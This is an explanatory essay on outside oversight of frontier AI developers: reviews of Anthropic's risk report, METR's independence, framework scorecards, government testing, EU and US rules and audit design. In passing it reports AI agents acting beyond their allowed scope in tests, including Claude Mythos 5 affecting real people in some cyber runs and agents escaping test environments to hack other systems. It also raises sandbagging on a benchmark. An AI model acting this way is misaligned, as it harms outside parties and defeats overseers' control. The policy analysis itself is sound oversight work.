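Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect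 the risk if it were higher.

If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the "low risk" finding may not hold for the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence indicated. They worked only from the internal version of the report and did not examine the underlying systems. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

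METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

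METR also studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using interviews and about 11 weeks of access to company data. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, but redactions limited the detail it could give, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing what caused the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable defence of some redactions, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

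METR's reviews do not test whether customers can misuse the models. A developer that cites them as evidence about weapons or cyberattacks by customers would be overstating what they cover.

### Is METR independent enough?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away.

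The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for asking difficult questions. A fixed-term contract would help, especially if it let METR announce that Anthropic had ended its access early.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Donations fund it and it takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's unfavourable findings about Anthropic are some evidence that these ties don't control its conclusions, but they can't show what it would do if a finding threatened its relationship with a developer.

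The size of an embedded team limits how much it can examine. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. A small team can still be useful if it says which areas it didn't reach, so that readers don't assume those areas were examined.

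### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

Reviewers need no special access to score public documents, so they can cover many more companies. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared 12 developers' safety frameworks using 65 weighted criteria. They scored each framework on every criterion and gave quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

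The four areas they scored had similar medians but very different room for improvement:

| Area | Median | Score if one company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | 20% | 75% |
| **Risk treatment** | 21% | 54% |
| **Risk identification** | 16% | 47% |
| **Risk analysis and evaluation** | 17% | 39% |

Governance is the easiest area to improve, because other industries already know how to appoint a risk officer or set up internal audits. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Even the leading developers find it harder to analyse risks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

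Another team might have chosen different criteria or weights. The criteria build on earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the scorers. The scorers' reasoning matters more than the total scores because a company can read the objection to its own wording and decide whether it is fair.

### Voluntary government testing

Government testers may know things about weapons and foreign attackers that private evaluators can't. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, access to major new models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It can warn a developer about a model, but the agreements are voluntary and don't give it the power to block a release.

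A testing agreement should specify who may publish the results. When Anthropic defended Fable 5's safeguards in the summer of 2026, it cited CAISI's tests of them. A statement from CAISI describing its methods and the limits of its access would have been stronger evidence than Anthropic's summary.

Outside testing can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and the model ran without its cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Four earlier incidents also happened in tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic, in which a configuration error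 had connected the models to the internet. A developer should therefore inspect an evaluator's test environment as carefully as its own before handing over a model.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second route for federal testing, limited to cyber abilities. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

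Officials had to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn why its model qualified.

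The other is a voluntary arrangement under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before partners get access, which may happen well before public release. A company that planned to give banks and utilities a model on 1 October would give the government access as early as 1 September. This access must come with suitable protection for the developer's secrets, including against insiders, because a model on a government network is another copy or connection the company has to track.

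The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This stops officials from claiming such a power under that section, but it doesn't ban licensing or cancel powers they have under other laws, such as those behind the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

### Preparing for a secret threshold

Security is a serious reason to keep the benchmark classified. A realistic test might contain unfixed software flaws or reveal what the NSA knows about attacking networks. Foreign governments could also learn from it which abilities US officials worry about most. If developers could see the questions, they might train models to do badly on them without making the models less dangerous.

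The case against secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally. A developer that can't read the standard can't build to it or effectively dispute a mistaken result. A company with security-cleared staff and contacts in government may learn more about the standard than a start-up does. Officials could answer much of this criticism while keeping current test questions secret, by describing the kinds of ability they measure, releasing some retired questions and letting cleared outside experts review the scoring.

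Until they do, past decisions can help a developer estimate where the threshold is. Suppose its model that scored 40 on an internal hacking test was not covered, but its model that scored 70 was. If the internal test ranks models in roughly the same way as the classified one, the threshold lies between those scores, and the developer should prepare as though a model that scores 50 will be covered. The estimate could be wrong if the two tests rank models differently or if the classified test changes without notice.

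The company can also request a decision early enough to change its plans, keep 30 days free in its release schedule, and have some staff apply for security clearance. It should set its own cyber threshold in the meantime, because a model below the government's threshold could still help criminals. The classified benchmark also does not cover biological weapons.

### The European Commission's powers

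Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models without a company's consent. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, evaluate a model through its interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company for breaking the rules, refusing access or supplying misleading information.

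The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company broke the law, but the investigation could produce the first official answer on whether the Act's research exemption covers tests like these.

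A developer can prepare for an investigation by keeping its risk assessments, test logs and incident records in a form it could hand over within days. It should also decide in advance how to give an outside expert safe access to test a model. If it has to arrange that access at short notice during an investigation, it may delay the Commission or expose the model's weights.

### What makes audits change behaviour

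Other dangerous industries have decades of experience with compulsory security checks. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, compared seven US schemes by their own count, though one of their tables lists eight. The schemes cover fields such as nuclear power, chemical plants, health records and payment cards. The researchers found four elements that a working scheme needs, and examples of what happened where one was weak:

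| Element | Example of weakness |
|---|---|
| **Leadership and capacity:** legal authority, expertise and enough staff | Staff investigating health-data breaches fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose |
| **Security requirements:** a clear standard to check against | Officials left cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade |
| **Verification:** audits, inspections, scans and reports | Some scanners used to certify payment-card security missed known flaws |
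| **Enforcement:** fines, lost contracts or bad publicity | Some power companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, and Congress made penalties possible in 2005 |

Security gaps can go unnoticed when organisations certify themselves. The US Defense Department used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found that some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work. Health regulators also found gaps when they began auditing organisations that had previously assessed themselves.

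Audits also work better when they have consequences. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators rarely use their harshest penalties and usually require a plan with steps and deadlines for fixing the problem. They keep fines or the loss of a licence for serious or repeated failures. Many auditors also advise companies on how to comply, which can improve security faster than a list of faults but makes the auditor less independent.

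Rigid standards are easier to audit, but companies may comply with them and stop thinking about attackers. Flexible standards can fit different companies and new threats, but someone competent then has to judge whether each company's plan is good enough. Frontier AI probably needs a mixture. For instance, a regulator could require every developer to have two people approve access to weights, but leave each developer to show how it would stop a particular jailbreak.

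By this standard, the Illinois law is strong on verification and weak on requirements.

### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues then set out four ways to govern the security of frontier AI:

| Option | Level of security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government-enforced standards** for all high-risk developers | High | High | Heavy |
| **Authorisation for federal use**, which developers need before agencies can use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
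| **Industry-led certification** by a consortium | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| **Self-regulation**, with government help on standards, intelligence and testing | Low | Low | Light |

Only government-enforced standards would apply to a developer that wanted neither federal contracts nor an industry certificate. They would also be the most likely to require protection against foreign states. But they would need an act of Congress, and they could slow innovation and burden smaller firms. Federal authorisation would be easier to start, but a company could avoid it by giving up government business. An industry consortium would understand the technology well but might set weak standards to keep its members.

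The ratings are the researchers' judgement. They had too little public data to determine which existing scheme produces the best security, and relatively few of the people they interviewed worked at AI companies at the time. The case for compulsory standards is also stronger if the models pose a greater risk of catastrophe.

Current federal policy is closest to self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass outside reviews that differ greatly in difficulty.

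### California's "trust but verify"

SB 53 combines trust in companies' expertise with some government oversight. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning. Developers have much of the technical knowledge, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then check their claims. Over time, this evidence should help legislators write better rules, which would ease the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe.

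The report calls the law a critical first step. It recommends that California build its capacity for outside evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also treats early decisions as important, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in these decisions. One now works at Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor works at the California office that receives incident reports.

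So far, California has trusted developers more than it has checked them. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that even Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough". The auditor laws provide auditors who could do this checking, but developers don't have to hire them.

Newsom's September order could change that. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he asked experts to consider requiring developers to host an independent verification organisation on site for regular audits. The organisation would also check developers' frameworks, risk assessments and an emergency shut-off for frontier models. Another proposal would make loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack reportable even when nobody is hurt. Legislators would still have to decide who appoints and pays the verifiers. If the state appointed and paid them,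 a developer could not remove a verifier for finding a problem, whereas Anthropic could have removed METR.
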